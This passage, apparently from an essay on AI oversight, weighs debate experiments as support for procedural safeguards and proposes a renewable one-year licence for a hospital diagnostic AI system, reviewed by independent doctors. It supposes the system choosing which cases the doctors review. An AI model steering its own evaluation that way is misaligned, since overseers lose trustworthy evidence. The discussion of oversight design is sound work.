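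The debate experiments give some support to procedural safeguards, since judgements were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. However, both sides had similar abilities, and the judge could rely on verified quotations. There is no comparable evidence that a hearing would help against one far stronger persuader with no capable opponent.

The board could make its decision easier to reverse, so that it depends less on winning the argument. A one-year licence for ten hospitals, renewed only if independent doctors find few missed diagnoses, would limit the damage if all nine members had been wrong. This protection would depend on who collected the results, because if the system chose which cases the doctors reviewed, the board would be relying on it again.
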